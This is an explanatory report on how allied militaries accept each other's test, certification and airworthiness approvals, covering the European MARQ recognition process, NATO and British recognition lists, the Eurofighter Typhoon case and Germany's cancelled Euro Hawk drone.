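# Mutual recognition of test and certification results among allied militaries

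## What it means to accept another nation's test results

Mutual recognition of test and certification results means that allied armed forces rely on one another's tests, certificates and safety approvals instead of repeating the work. Allies do this, to varying degrees, with aircraft, munitions and secure software, and there are proposals to do it with military artificial intelligence. Recognition is mutual only when each country relies on the other's results. It can also be one-way, as when a small country buys aircraft and accepts the results of the large country that builds them.

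Suppose nation A has built and tested a combat drone flown by AI software. Nation B, an ally, wants to buy the drone or expects its own pilots to fly beside A's drones. B has to decide whether to test the drone again.

European air forces now face versions of this choice. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*, the Netherlands will acquire prototypes of these American combat drones and learn to use them alongside an American experimental unit in Nevada. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the U.S. air command in Europe is working to make a wide mix of future allied drones operate together. Airbus is offering the German air force the Valkyrie, a drone from the American company Kratos, with European software, but Germany has yet to choose. *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost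 Bat Rapid Procurement Plan* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October that Germany had given up a quick purchase of a different drone and that the wider competition would probably run into the next decade.

### Five things B could accept

Accepting another nation's test results can mean several things. Suppose nation A flew its drone 200 times while engineers jammed the satellite navigation. The drone held its course on 190 flights and strayed on 10. A's certifying body judged that good enough and approved the drone for service. Nation B could accept the raw data, the test method, the verdict, the body that gave the verdict, or the remaining risk, and each takes more trust than the one before.

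The raw data are the flight logs. If B accepts them, it uses A's measurements as evidence and draws its own conclusion. B has to trust that A's instruments worked, that nobody left out the bad flights, and that the drone in the logs is the one on offer. It can check much of this by redoing the calculations or repeating a few flights. Civil regulators have a long-standing arrangement of this kind for chemicals. The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* require member countries to accept one another's safety data "for assessment purposes", provided the laboratories followed common test guidelines and rules of good practice. Each country can still make its own assessment of the data.

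The method is everything nation A decided before the first flight: which jammers to use, at what distance, over what terrain, and how far off course counts as straying. Nation B could check the logs without error and still miss a danger that A never tested for. So accepting the method means trusting A's engineers to have thought of the right things to test.

Allies can settle some of this in advance by agreeing on a common procedure. NATO's usual instrument is the standardization agreement, or STANAG, which NATO defines as an agreement among member nations to apply a common standard, in full or in part, with or without reservations. A STANAG binds only the nations that ratify it. The *standardimisleping* entry in an Estonian database of military terms on Sõnaveeb notes, citing NATO's glossary, that a nation may ratify a STANAG without implementing it at home if it lacks the prerequisites.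 Ratification by two nations is therefore weak evidence that their laboratories run the same test.

B starts relying on A's judgement when it accepts A's verdict. "Fit for service" is A's opinion that 190 successful flights out of 200 is good enough. Somebody in A decided that straying on one flight in twenty was tolerable, perhaps because A flies the drone over open sea, where a stray aircraft endangers few people. If B treats A's approval as if B had issued it, without reviewing the evidence, B has accepted a certificate and, quite possibly without knowing it, the reasoning about the open sea.

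Accepting the authority goes further, because it covers future verdicts on aircraft that have not been built. Governments call this recognition, a formal finding that another nation's approving body works well enough for others to rely on its output within a stated scope. In *6.5 Recognition of other Aviation Authorities*, from Australia's military air regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), recognition means that the other authority applies a "credible and defensible aviation safety framework", and the assessment behind it does not look at particular aircraft. B is trusting the institution's staff, its rules and its willingness to refuse approval.

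The last item is the residual risk, the danger that remains after testing and fixing, which here is the one flight in twenty. If B recognises A's authority, it can still agree with the finding but reject the drone as wrong for its own purposes. It gives up that choice when it lets A accept the risk on its behalf, and it has to believe that A's official weighed the lives of B's pilots and the worth of B's missions as B would have.

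B wants assurance, which to engineers means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence and argument for it. B can get this by accepting different combinations of the items on the list, and nations seldom accept one item whole and refuse the rest. For example, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) recognises foreign regulators but warns that no one in British military aviation may use their work without further analysis. The British official responsible for the airworthiness of the aircraft type concerned must still understand and assess that work.

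Australia has a similar mixture, and spells it out. The principle in DASA's *Chapter 7 Initial and Continued Airworthiness* is that once a competent authority has reviewed the evidence and run or witnessed the tests, it is unnecessary for DASA to do so again. But the applicant must first meet five conditions:

- The foreign certificate falls within the scope and caveats of Australia's recognition of the authority.
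- The authority has enough experience with that sort of design.
- The applicant understands how the foreign requirements differ from Australia's and has dealt with the differences.
- The applicant has done the same for differences in how, where and in what version Australia will use the aircraft.
- The applicant has identified any safety risks tied to the foreign certification, and has eliminated them or reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

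Accepting another nation's test results saves Australia a great deal of testing, but reviewing and assessing those results takes a fair amount of work. DASA still issues the final certificate itself.

### Whether it is the same drone

All of the above assumes that A tested the same configuration that B will use. The configuration is the exact version of the hardware, the software and, for AI, the trained model. Changing any of these makes a new configuration, and the old results may no longer apply.

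The Valkyrie combat drone shows how much can depend on whether one nation accepts another's test results. It has been flying in the United States since 2019, according to Defence Blog's *Airbus prepares Valkyrie combat drone for German Air Force*. *Airbus and Kratos Fly Valkyrie Drone in Europe for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that it made its first European flight on September 29, 2026, taking off with rocket assistance from an unnamed test site in northern Europe and reaching Mach 0.8. Airbus is giving the aircraft its own mission system, which includes AI software named MindShare. Airbus (2026) says MindShare replaces the missing pilot and can coordinate groups of aircraft. The company presented the September flight as preparation for later flight tests with that mission system.

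A German official could therefore learn a lot about the wings and engine from seven years of American flying, but very little about how MindShare would behave in the same airframe. If Germany bought the aircraft, it could sensibly accept the American data on the wings and engine, but it would need other evidence about MindShare.

DASA extends the comparison to "Configuration, Role and Environment", where the role is the job and the environment is the place. B might take a drone that A approved for watching convoys in a desert and, without changing any code, use it to escort fighters over the Baltic in winter. The configuration would be the same, but A's certificate would be a poor match for the new role and environment.

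AI makes it harder to keep even the configuration constant. The American unit that the Dutch are joining exists partly to refine the drones' autonomy continuously, through rapid feedback between operators and developers. This is a sensible way to improve software, but a test report can describe a version that the unit has already replaced.

### Who decides

Within one country, the decision to use a new weapon or aircraft usually involves several parties. Testers measure what the system does. A certifying authority compares the evidence with the requirements and decides whether the system meets them. Someone must then accept the remaining risk, which is a separate decision from certification.

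American rules are unusually explicit about that last person. Slides from a National Defense Industrial Association event, NDIA (2015), quote the Pentagon's purchasing instruction as it stood in January of that year. Before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, a named official must have accepted the risk:

| Level of risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The program manager |
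| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, above the program manager |
| High | The component acquisition executive, higher again |

The American safety standard MIL-STD-882E requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before an official accepts a serious or high risk, according to the passage reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. If mishaps in service show that a hazard is worse than previously thought, an official must accept the risk again at its revised level.

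According to earlier slides from a 2012 NDIA event, an acceptance of risk holds only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment, and the same hazard may need several acceptances if the risk rises from one event to the next. An American acceptance therefore does not automatically carry over from one American test to another, and it seems unlikely to carry over to a foreign air force with its own bases, crews and missions.

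Accountability is one of two further reasons why this responsibility stays national. If the drone strays off course and hits one of B's aircraft, B's government will have to answer to its parliament and to the pilot's family, and an ally's judgment that the drone was acceptable would be a poor justification.

The other reason is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. According to a 2006 guide to these reviews by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a state buying a weapon must carry out its own review rather than simply rely on the seller's view or another state's evaluation. It should also obtain all the relevant data from the seller before buying. Much as with safety, B may use other people's data but must reach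 its own verdict. The ICRC's reason is that a weapon can be lawful when used in one way and unlawful when used in another, and only B knows how it intends to use the weapon.

Flying alongside A's drone requires less of B than buying it, because B needs no certificate of its own for an aircraft it does not own. Someone in B must still decide whether its pilots should share airspace with the drone. In Australia, the most basic level of recognition supports decisions like this, such as whether to join an exercise with foreign military aircraft, but the commander still makes the decision.

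### Different tests and different lines

When nation B hesitates to accept nation A's approval, the cause may be a difference in method or risk tolerance, and the remedy depends on which it is.

Suppose two armies test the same parachute. One counts how often it fails to open. The other uses sensors on a dummy to measure how fast it lands. Their methods differ, so they have measured different things. Even if the first army is honest and competent, its count doesn't include landing speeds. The second army has to run that test itself or hope to recover the speeds from the first army's recordings.

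Suppose both armies count failures to open in the same way, and both find one failure in 10,000 jumps. The first army approves the parachute. The second rejects it because it requires a failure rate no higher than one in 50,000. Neither army has made a mistake, and another thousand jumps would not resolve the disagreement, because the armies differ in risk tolerance, the highest level of risk at which a nation's responsible official will still approve use. The second army can accept all of the first army's test results and make its own decision based on them.

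If B sees only a certificate that the parachute passed, it cannot tell whether anyone measured how hard the parachute landed or what limit counted as a pass. Differences in what armies measure and in what they accept are also linked, because an army that does not mind hard landings is unlikely to spend money measuring them.

Nations can even use different kinds of rules to decide which risks are acceptable. The American system sorts hazards into risk levels and specifies which official may accept the risk at each level. The Australian system requires people to eliminate a risk or reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". A hazard that an American program manager could accept as low risk might still need a fix in Australia if the fix were cheap and easy.

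### What nations gain and what they risk

The savings can be large. The OECD estimates that its chemical data system saves governments and producers more than EUR 309 million a year. This report has no comparable figure for military testing, but DASA says it is an "immense undertaking" to certify a new aircraft with no earlier certificate to build on, and that recognition frees its people to work on whatever is unique to Australia. When an ally wants equipment soon, the time saved matters as much as the money. Forces that can rely on each other's approvals also find it easier to fly together, swap parts and repair each other's aircraft.

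Countries that accept nation A's test results without repeating the tests also accept any mistakes its laboratory made, because no second test would catch them. Nation B may also apply a correct result from A to conditions where it no longer holds. Over the years, a nation that rarely tests anything can lose the people who would know what to ask about another nation's results. It would still formally decide whether to accept them, but without the expertise to judge them.

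How serious these dangers are depends on the property in question. For military AI, one of the hardest is robustness, which is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs are unfamiliar, degraded or chosen by an opponent. A drone that learned to recognise trucks from summer photographs may encounter them under snow or through a muddy camera, or the enemy may have painted them in a pattern designed to fool its particular software.

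Unlike the parachute, the drone faces an enemy who could exploit its weaknesses. The logs that would let nation B judge nation A's work for itself also list the conditions in which the drone goes wrong, so A has good reason to restrict them to a few people. B may therefore find it much easier to get the certificate than the data behind it.

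## Recognising another nation's military airworthiness authority

In most allied countries, a military airworthiness authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe to fly and whether the firms that build and maintain the aircraft are competent. France divides the job between two authorities, and the American army, navy and air force each have their own.

When several countries buy the same aircraft, their authorities can each have to approve the design under different rules. In Aerospace's *Harmonising airworthiness* (2015), Air Vice-Marshal Martin Clark, then technical director of Britain's Military Aviation Authority, traced European efforts to reduce this duplication to the early 2000s, when falling defence budgets drew attention to the cost of joint programmes. In November 2008 the 26 countries taking part in the European Defence Agency, an EU body for defence cooperation, agreed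 to set up a forum of their airworthiness authorities. The forum wrote common rules, the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs), which each country could adopt in full or in part. The countries did not want a central regulator, which Clark thought would have been "wholly inappropriate" on grounds of sovereignty. The forum also wrote a procedure for deciding whether to rely on another country's authority.

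The forum first published that procedure in 2013. The current version, edition 3.2 of the European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025), is recommended practice, and authorities may adapt it. The agency argues that an authority that takes another's work "at face value" risks ending up with a product below its own usual standard, because countries may test to different standards, follow different processes and tolerate different levels of risk. It considers "look and compare" the only way to reach an informed judgement that others can audit.

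### What the authorities compare

Suppose nation B wants to rely on approvals from nation A's authority. A's authority first describes itself in writing by answering the Military Authorities Recognition Question Set, or MARQ. This has four parts:

- **Part A, the authority itself:** its legal powers, organisation and rules.
- **Part B, airworthiness inspection:** how it makes sure that aircraft stay safe in service.
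- **Part C, production oversight:** how it checks that manufacturers follow the rules.
- **Part D, aircraft certification:** how it examines and approves designs.

Part A is compulsory. Country B chooses from the other parts according to what it needs, so a country that only wants to share repair workshops can leave out aircraft certification.

The MARQ is a list of safety goals drawn from two manuals of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The goals are arranged in up to four levels, with narrower goals supporting broader ones. One broad goal is that A's law provides for airworthiness rules and for an authority with the power to check that people follow them. The narrower goals beneath it include the authority's power to register aircraft, issue type certificates (formal approvals of a design) and suspend approvals it has given. A has to explain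 how it meets each goal and cite the relevant regulations.

B then judges whether A meets each goal fully, partly or not at all. A can miss a goal and still win recognition if the two authorities agree that the shortfall is too small to matter, or that A deals with the problem by other means. B can also take on extra checks itself, which lets it recognise an authority it considers weak in one area, though it then has to do some of the work it had hoped to avoid.

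The process does not cover A's certification code, the technical requirements that A's designs must satisfy. According to the agency, assessing the code would take months instead of the three to four days its members agreed on. Recognition as a whole takes longer than those few days. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Military Airworthiness Recognition (MMAR)* allows up to a year, including several months of intensive work, with a team of up to five specialists. The authority still describes its review as "comparative and subjective". Its staff look at how the other authority is organised and how it works, and do not check its findings on any particular aircraft.

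Nation A's drone, for example, strayed off course on one flight in twenty. By the end of the recognition process, nation B should know who in A could approve the drone, what procedure they had to follow and how A accepts risk. B would still have to decide whether that failure rate was good enough for its own air force.

### The thirteen steps

The European process has three phases. Steps 1 to 6 prepare the assessment, steps 7 to 10 carry it out, and steps 11 to 13 keep the recognition up to date.

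1. B decides what it wants from recognition, such as shared maintenance or quicker approval of a certain aircraft, and sets the scope to match.
2. A and B tell each other about legal or political constraints, including intellectual property rights.
3. They agree which of A's functions and regulations B will assess.
4. They choose the parts of the MARQ, assign staff and set a timetable.
5. They sign a recognition agreement, which commits both to the work.
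6. They send a copy to the European Defence Agency, which keeps a forecast of planned recognitions.
7. B studies A's answers, visits A to check them and writes a report.
8. A and B sign implementing arrangements, which are the terms on which B may use A's approvals.
9. B issues a certificate of recognition.
10. B sends the certificate and the arrangements to the agency for its records.
11. B reviews the recognition from time to time, and A reports any significant change in between.
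12. A and B amend the arrangements if they need to.
13. They send the amendments to the agency.

Step 7 involves the most judgement. The agency wants visitors who are impartial, experienced and trained in auditing, and who have the security clearance they need. Several countries may visit A together to save time, but each team must decide for itself which goals A has missed and whether it can tolerate the gaps. Two countries could therefore see the same presentations and reach different decisions.

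The certificate in step 9 names the fields in which B considers A competent. Before B can use A's approvals and reports, it also needs a programme scope, which lists the aircraft, products and firms for which it may use them. The scope and any conditions go in an annex to the implementing arrangements.

B gives up very little authority under these arrangements. Under the agency's template, B can still decide how much risk to accept and take immediate action on its own aircraft, as long as it tells A and explains why. A does not become liable when B uses its approvals, so B cannot use the recognition to hold A responsible if a part that A approved fails on B's aircraft.

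The agency suggests a review about every four years. Between reviews, A should promptly report changes that could undermine B's confidence, such as rewritten regulations, a serious loss of qualified staff or a change in its independence from the defence ministry. If the review leads B to change the scope of the recognition, the two authorities repeat steps 1 to 10, but can concentrate on what is different.

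B can suspend or withdraw its recognition at any time by writing to A and the agency. A change in B's own needs is reason enough. Under the template, the implementing arrangements also stop automatically if A no longer meets the conditions for its certificate. But if one side suspends its commitments over a dispute, the approvals already exchanged remain valid. The agency cannot overrule either country and can only record what they decide and advise the others.

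### Using the approval as it is, or reviewing it again

The agency's template gives B two ways to use an approval from A. Under "acceptance", B uses the approval as it is and issues nothing of its own. Under "validation", B reviews some or all of it again, treats it as a contribution to its own process and then issues its own approval. The annex for each aircraft should specify which applies.

Norway sets different conditions for different approvals from the same ally, even for a single aircraft. The Norwegian Military Airworthiness Authority's *NMAAs recognized by Military Airworthiness Authority* (2026) lists the British approvals that Norway can use for the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft. British type approvals are "subject to validation", but British approvals of the organisations that design and maintain the aircraft are not. Norway also recognises Australia's type certificate for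 the F-35A fighter without this condition. Some recognition is limited by aircraft configuration. Norway recognises Dutch approvals of maintenance organisations for the C-130J transport, but only for what that aircraft has in common with the C-130H.

Italy's recognition of Britain and the United States is also limited to specific documents from specific organisations. For the F-35, the Italian Ministry of Defence (2026) lists recommendations, assessments and reports from the U.S. Navy. From the U.S. Air Force, it also lists the type certificate and the requirements behind it. From Britain, it lists the certificates that release an aircraft to fly after maintenance, but only from selected Royal Air Force organisations.

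### Four authorities and the Typhoon

Italy, Germany, Spain and Britain used the recognition process for the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft they developed together. They hoped to save time and money when certifying modifications. They set out at the start of 2015 to recognise one another's authorities within about a year. The Military Aviation Authority's *Italian, German, Spanish and UK MAAs conduct Recognition* (2016) describes this as probably the first time that a group of nations had done so simultaneously.

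The British, German, Italian and Spanish authorities used only parts A and D of the MARQ, which cover the authority itself and aircraft certification. Each finished its written answers by spring and sent them to the other three. In July the Italian, German and Spanish teams spent three days with the British authority. In September three British specialists visited each of the other countries for three days, and PowerPoint presentations took up almost all the time on those visits.

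The visitors found four quite different institutions. Germany had set up its authority only that year, but its engineers had been certifying aircraft designs for more than 40 years, a practice that began after dozens of fatal accidents with the F-104 Starfighter. Spain's authority relied on a public institute for technical expertise and left the register of military aircraft to the air force. Italy's also regulated police and coastguard aircraft and had some responsibility for procurement.

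The other three were most curious about the British practice of letting officials in an aircraft's project office approve minor modifications on behalf of the regulator. These officials also had to deliver the project, which gave them a reason to approve the modifications. The visitors wanted to know how the regulator kept that from affecting safety decisions.

All four authorities recognised one another, and their representatives signed the certificates in Munich on January 28, 2016. Three days of presentations gave the teams little time to learn how an authority behaves under pressure from a minister to approve an aircraft quickly. But they had also spent part of the summer reading each other's answers, and they asked a good question about the British project offices.

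It is harder to say how much the four countries saved. The 2016 British announcement referred to the "potential" to avoid duplicated work on the Typhoon. A year earlier, Clark had cited a European Defence Agency estimate that common certification procedures could cut development costs by about 10% and shorten programmes by up to half. That was a forecast for multinational aircraft projects in general, made before the four countries signed their certificates in Munich.

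### NATO's version

NATO uses aircraft but does not certify them. Its airworthiness policy of July 2013 requires an authority that NATO recognises to certify all aircraft that NATO owns, leases or charters, and all aircraft that countries operate on its behalf. The policy also treats certification as a sovereign responsibility, so NATO has to assess the national authorities that carry it out.

The policy took more than four years to become a working process. NATO (2018) described a 2017 trial with the Dutch authority, which in January 2018 became the first to win NATO recognition. To assess an authority, NATO puts together a team of at least two specialists nominated by national authorities and one from its own staff. The authority under assessment sends an overview of its system, its MARQ answers and other information, including any recognitions by other countries. The team studies these,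 asks for clarification and decides whether it needs to visit.

The team then recommends full or conditional recognition, and committees of the member countries must agree before NATO issues a certificate. NATO repeats the process every four years, or sooner after a significant change. By October 2019 it had issued eight certificates, including one to the Italian authority, which was responsible for NATO's Global Hawk drones.

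At a conference in Vilnius that month, NATO (2019) reported its assessors' lessons, including that "Recognition Certificates without Recognition Reports are useless". The assessors had hoped to use recognitions that countries had already given each other. But a certificate gives only the conclusion, while the report explains which goals the authority missed and why the other country accepted that. Countries also tend to recognise each other for a particular project, so a third party needs to know what the project was.

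Language was another difficulty. NATO's speaker, Richard Duriez, compared reading some national regulations to deciphering Egyptian hieroglyphs, with the ICAO manual and the European requirements as his Rosetta Stone. Assessors also had to work out whether each authority was independent of the people who fly and buy the aircraft. They saw no single correct structure. Each team relied on its experience and "common sense" to choose between full and conditional recognition, subject to agreement by the member countries.

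NATO expected recognition to help countries that buy all their aircraft abroad, because they could employ fewer people if they used documents from the country of origin "without further verification". Britain forbids anyone to use a recognised authority's work without further analysis. A small country may have little choice but to accept the documents as they are, since analysing them properly takes the specialists it hoped to do without, but it then depends almost entirely on the other authority having been right.

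Even large countries are short of these specialists. In 2018 the United States, a group of European authorities and NATO were running overlapping assessments. The American system had three tiers, covering flights by American personnel on foreign aircraft, maintenance and design approval. NATO proposed joint visits and a standard report in English, so that an authority would not have to explain its system afresh for each assessment. The questions used in the assessments already overlapped a good deal. According to the MAA, the European process is the basis for the one used by the "Five Eyes" air forces of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

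### Whom Britain recognises

The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2026), updated on August 25, lists 16 regulators in 13 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United States.

The scope of recognition varies, but most entries cover all four parts of the MARQ. Norway's entry covers the authority itself and airworthiness inspection but leaves out production oversight and aircraft certification. A British team could therefore use a Norwegian approval of a maintenance organisation but could not rely on this recognition to claim credit for Norway's certification of a design. Britain recognises one of the two French authorities for inspection and the other for production and certification.

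Ten of the 16 recognitions were due to expire between August and November 2026, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2025) of the previous November. By August, Britain had dealt with half of them:

| Authority | Expiry date in November 2025 | Expiry date in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | August 31, 2026 | June 9, 2030 |
| Netherlands | August 31, 2026 | August 31, 2027 |
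| Belgium | September 28, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Australia | September 30, 2026 | August 11, 2030 |
| New Zealand | September 30, 2026 | August 11, 2030 |
| Sweden | September 30, 2026 | Unchanged |
| U.S. Air Force | October 24, 2026 | February 28, 2030 |
| U.S. Army | October 24, 2026 | Unchanged |
| U.S. Navy | October 24, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Canada | November 30, 2026 | Unchanged |

The expiry dates for Britain's recognition of Belgium, Sweden, the U.S. Army, the U.S. Navy and Canada have now passed. The August list came out too early to show whether Britain renewed these recognitions, extended them or let them lapse.

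To renew its recognition of an ally's authority, the British authority repeats the whole process, including the visit, although familiarity makes it quicker. If it runs out of time, it can extend the old recognition by letter for less than a year, so a late renewal does not necessarily mean that Britain has lost confidence in the ally. It granted such an extension to Belgium, whose four-year recognition would otherwise have ended in October 2025, and later to the Netherlands.

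In mutual recognition, each country decides separately whether to recognise the other and for how long. Belgium's recognition of Britain runs until September 2029, almost three years after the listed expiry date of Britain's recognition of Belgium. Portugal recognises Britain, but Britain has not assessed Portugal because it has no current need to. Some countries set no expiry date. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Overview of recognised and recognising Military- and Civil Airworthiness Authorities* (2024) lists Spain's recognition as indefinite.

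### Buying an American aircraft under British rules

Suppose a British team wants to buy a transport aircraft that the U.S. Air Force has already certified, and to keep using the American company that maintains it. Britain recognises the U.S. Air Force for both certification and maintenance organisations, so the team can skip the year-long assessment. According to a footnote to the 2025 list, however, such reuse is "not automatically accepted", so the team must still make the case for each thing it wants to reuse.

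The team first needs a contract that gives it access to the American approvals and supporting documents for as long as Britain plans to fly the aircraft. Otherwise, years later, it could have a certificate but no access to the evidence behind it.

The maintenance company is the simpler part. The team compares the American and British rules line by line and explains how it will deal with the differences. British officials then read one of the American authority's audit reports on the company. They also arrange to observe one joint audit, ideally within 12 months of the recognition, to see how thorough the Americans are. If Britain is satisfied, it accepts the American approval instead of issuing its own. Similarly, under what DASA calls "prior acceptance", Australia can, within certain limits, accept a design certified by a recognised authority even if the design firm has no Australian approval.

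Certifying the aircraft itself takes more work. The British team can count American certification work towards its own, but it must first confirm that the Americans certified this aircraft under the procedures they described during recognition, since the U.S. Air Force may have used an older set of rules. The team then checks whether the American evidence fits the British configuration and the way Britain intends to use the aircraft.

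The recognition process did not assess the certification code, so someone in Britain must consider it at this point. Britain's benchmark is Defence Standard 00-970. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Military Air System Certification (MMAC)* allows a team to use another country's code if its requirements lead to comparable results and the level of safety is acceptable to the British authority.

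If the code is acceptable and the aircraft will do much the same job in much the same conditions, British officials can use the American findings as evidence of compliance. According to Clark, they would still have to examine differences in the British configuration, gaps in the American evidence, and safety requirements particular to Britain. If the British version had a different radio and would operate from rougher runways, for example, they might reuse the American findings on the engines but would need new evidence on the radio installation and the landing gear. After this assessment, Britain issues its own type certificate.

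According to the British manual, certain foreign flight clearances are valid only in the airspace of the country that issued them. The team may be able to use the evidence behind such a clearance, but it has to show that the evidence is appropriate for the British aircraft.

Two countries can agree to do without recognition for a particular activity, such as inspecting parts for cracks without damaging them, if both follow the same international standard for it. Britain also does not put the main civil regulators in Europe and the United States through the recognition process, because they work under ICAO standards that countries write into enforceable law. The convention behind those standards does not cover military aircraft, which is a large part of why military regulators have to spend so much time visiting one another.

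### Refuelling AWACS aircraft from the A330 tanker

Allies sometimes need to approve a combination of aircraft. NATO's E-3A AWACS, a radar surveillance aircraft, can now refuel in flight from a multinational unit's A330 MRTT tanker. NATO needed a separate clearance for the pair because aircraft that are safe on their own may not be safe when one is refuelling the other.

According to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO achieves key milestone with airworthiness certification for AWACS-MRTT refuelling operations*, the agency that manages the AWACS programme, the headquarters of the AWACS force and NATO's support and procurement agency coordinated the certification work. The Dutch air force's flight test centre, the tanker unit, the European Air Transport Command and the Air Refueling Certification Agency supported them.

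The allies worked on this clearance together, so they had less trouble interpreting each other's certificates afterwards. The clearance covers only the technical compatibility of these two aircraft types. NATO would need further evidence to clear its AWACS aircraft to refuel from a different tanker.

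## The Global Hawk drone in Germany and in NATO

Germany and NATO both bought versions of the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone that flies at about 60,000 feet. Northrop Grumman built both versions, and the U.S. Air Force had already flown Global Hawks for years. Germany cancelled its version, the Euro Hawk, in May 2013, after concluding that certification would cost hundreds of millions of euros and might still fail. NATO's version, the RQ-4D, received an Italian military type certificate in October 2019. The two cases give some idea of how much one country's experience with an aircraft helps another country's certifier.

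### The Euro Hawk

Germany wanted the Euro Hawk to take over the job of listening for radio and radar signals from its ageing Breguet Atlantic aircraft. According to Defense Industry Daily's *RQ-4 Euro Hawk UAV*, the defence ministry signed a EUR 430 million contract for a single prototype in January 2007 and planned to order more if the prototype met its goals. The contractor was a joint venture between Northrop Grumman, which supplied the aircraft, and the European company EADS, which supplied the sensor.

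The prototype first flew in California in June 2010 and reached Bavaria in July 2011. In January 2013 it made its first flight with the complete sensor system, in airspace closed to other traffic to prevent collisions. But a Global Hawk has to climb and descend through the airspace that airliners use, and Germany could hardly close that for every flight to intercept radar signals.

The ministry therefore needed a certificate for shared airspace but had trouble producing the documents. In spring 2013 a junior defence minister, Thomas Kossendey, said the certification work could cost another EUR 500 million to 600 million. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported that the ministry seemed to regard the American manufacturer's data as insufficient for European certification. Germany could have run its own tests to get the missing information, but they would have cost hundreds of millions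 of euros.

It is unclear whether Northrop Grumman had the data and kept them confidential, or had never produced them in the form a European certifier would want. A better contract can give a buyer access to confidential data, but if nobody ever recorded the data, somebody has to run new tests.

Years of American flying did little to help the German certifiers. An air force that has worked with the manufacturer from the start can approve an aircraft partly because its own engineers watched the tests and know the weak points. It can also restrict flights where they have doubts. Its engineers may never need to write all this down for an outsider, so the approval may leave no record that a foreign certifier can use. A foreign certifier will want to know how the manufacturer tested the flight software, or what the drone does when it loses its radio link, and a good safety record does not provide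 that information.

The prototype also lacked automatic collision avoidance. A Northrop Grumman spokesperson told the newspaper Die Zeit that it would have been the only Euro Hawk without such a system. This suggests that the company meant to fit one to the later aircraft, but Germany would still have needed evidence that it worked.

### Warnings, costs and the manufacturers' reply

German officials had known about the certification risk from the start. Five defence ministers held office between the start of planning in 2001 and the cancellation, according to DW's *Chronicle* (2013), and a parliamentary inquiry spent the summer of 2013 investigating which of them were responsible.

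In the German parliament's debate on the inquiry's report (Bundestag, 2013), Joachim Spatz, a member of the governing coalition, quoted warnings written in 2001 by General Kujat, then head of the armed forces. Kujat had written that much remained to be done before any unmanned aircraft could fly in controlled airspace, and that the American position on releasing technology would be important. According to Spatz, the director of the German military's aircraft test centre told the inquiry that officials had put little effort into such questions. The warnings were clear enough, though Spatz had a political reason to dwell on them, since the parties in power in 2001 were in opposition by 2013.

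Markus Grübel, also from the coalition, reported that the Federal Audit Office had found the officials who negotiated before the contract naive, because they had missed or misjudged the certification risks. He said it had also found that the ministry's leaders acted once their staff described the problems to them. But the auditor Angelika Bauch told the inquiry that "project controls did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011, according to Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures*.

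According to Spatz, the government had spent or committed 85% of the costs when Thomas de Maizière became defence minister in 2011, and 93% by the time the ministry's leadership learned of the difficulties. A certifier who finds a gap in the evidence that late can stop the purchase of more aircraft but cannot recover much of the money spent on the first.

According to OSW (2013), a Polish research institute, the contract also let Northrop Grumman refuse to disclose information to third parties, and the ministry cited this when it denied the audit office part of the documentation. OSW considered the ministry's refusal contrary to German law.

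Estimates of the money already spent vary:

- AIN's *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (2013) cited German press reports of EUR 508 million.
- Defense Industry Daily gives EUR 562 million for development and test flights.
- A ministry report of June 2013 put the money committed at EUR 662 million, according to the Atlantic Council's *German Defense Minister Says Euro Hawk Termination Partly Due to US Export*.
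- A later Bundestag document gives a figure of up to EUR 668 million spent.

Some of the difference probably comes from counting money that the government had promised but not yet paid.

Of the EUR 662 million, EUR 360 million was for the sensor, which the government hoped to install in another aircraft. Rainer Arnold, a Social Democrat, told parliament that nobody had completed the sensor's operational tests and that the project was therefore practically worthless. Grübel replied to such criticism that Germany had avoided spending EUR 600 million on four more aircraft and about as much again on certification. If certification had then failed, he said, Germany would have had "five Euro Hawks for five German technology museums".

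The manufacturers rejected this account. The joint venture, EuroHawk GmbH, and its two parent companies said in a joint statement that the full system had performed "flawlessly and safely" throughout the flight tests and that reports of excessive certification costs were inaccurate. Even if the system did perform that well, this would not have helped the ministry much, because an aircraft can fly safely through a test programme without generating all the evidence that a certifier requires. Aviation Week's *German Euro Hawk Probe Highlights Differing Cost Estimates* described Northrop Grumman and the minister as far apart on costs. Germany never did the certification work, so nobody can say whose estimate was closer.

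Certification was the main reason for the cancellation, but the ministry had others. The U.S. Air Force wanted to stop flying the Block 20 and Block 30 versions of the Global Hawk, and the Euro Hawk was a Block 20. Germany feared that spare parts and support would become more expensive. American export restrictions would also have kept Germany from moving the mission planning system to Europe before 2017.

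Germany later brought its powers over military certification together in a single aviation office, partly to speed up approvals, according to another Bundestag document.

### NATO's RQ-4D

Fifteen NATO countries jointly bought five RQ-4Ds for a base at Sigonella in Sicily, under the Alliance Ground Surveillance programme. After the Euro Hawk was cancelled, two members of Germany's governing coalition and members of the opposition Left Party wanted the country to leave this programme too. *Deutsche Beteiligung am NATO-Programm „Alliance Ground Surveillance“* (Hunko, Gehrcke and colleagues, 2013) stated that the drones could at first fly only in military airspace, and that nobody had budgeted for the collision-avoidance sensor needed to fly in Italian airspace more generally.

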